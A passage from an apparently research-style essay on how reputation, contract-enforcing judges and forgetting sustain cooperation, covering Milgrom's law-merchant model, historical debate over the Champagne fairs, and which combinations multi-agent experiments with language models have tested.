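Milgrom and colleagues also considered a corrupt judge that threatens to falsely report that an honest agent has an unpaid judgment unless the agent pays a bribe. They found an equilibrium in which agents refuse, because an agent that pays once expects the judge to demand more in every later round. In the example above, an agent that pays can gain at most 1.9 points by defecting in that round and never trading honestly again, while an agent that refuses misses one round but keeps a future worth 3.6 points. The judge gains nothing from the threat and loses its fee for the round.

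A real offender who bribes the judge to hide an unpaid judgment is harder to stop. With a record that looks clean, the offender could make 1.9 points by defecting on its next partner, and share them with the judge. Milgrom and colleagues thought this was the hardest form of corruption to deter and left the problem unsolved. Auditing the judge, as Kessinger and Plotkin suggest, might deter it.

Historians dispute whether medieval trade worked this way. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts at the fairs that inspired the model. Milgrom and colleagues noted that the fairs controlled who could enter and could jail cheats. The model's mathematics doesn't depend on this history, but the fairs are weak evidence that such a system can work without a stronger authority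 behind it. The model also has only one market, whereas an agent with an unpaid judgment could move to a rival platform that doesn't share the judge's records.

Another model, *The social leverage effect*, predicts that institutions work best in populations already inclined to cooperate, because institutions depend on people who resist temptations such as bribes. It cites a comparison of 23 societies in which people with no outside incentive to be honest were more honest where institutions were better. Good institutions could also produce this pattern by teaching people to be honest.

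### Which combinations have artificial agents faced?

None of the experiments with artificial agents described in earlier sections varied reputation, institutions and forgetting independently. Some came close to testing a combination, but they kept at least one part of it fixed.

| Combination | Closest experiment | What it didn't vary or include |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reputation and institution | Wu and Silva's Harvest game, where learners could remove those with bad reputations from play | The beam was always available, and no central body controlled it |
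| Reputation and forgetting | CoopEval, where agents saw only recent rounds of a stranger's record | The number of rounds in the main comparison |
| Institution and forgetting | The governance graph, where warnings and suspensions expired | How long they lasted |
| All three | The governance graph, which also made each firm's conduct public | Changing partners: the same two firms kept meeting |

*The Memory Curse* varied the length of the record, but its agents kept the same partners and had no institution. In the apology experiment by Ufeoshi and colleagues, offenders could compensate their victims, as they do under the law merchant, but no judge could order them to, and strangers would not have learned that an offender had failed to do so.

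The table of failures therefore has large gaps for artificial agents. None of these experiments let an agent bribe a judge or return under a new name. The calculations above suggest which combinations should withstand agents that do either, but they assume that every agent works out its best move.

Language models gained nothing from the fuller records in CoopEval, so they may also find a combination harder to use than any one of its parts. The law merchant would give them much less to read, since an agent needs to know only whether its partner has an unpaid judgment. But the prompt might have to include an explanation of what an unpaid judgment implies, as it did for the single digits that replaced gossip in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues.
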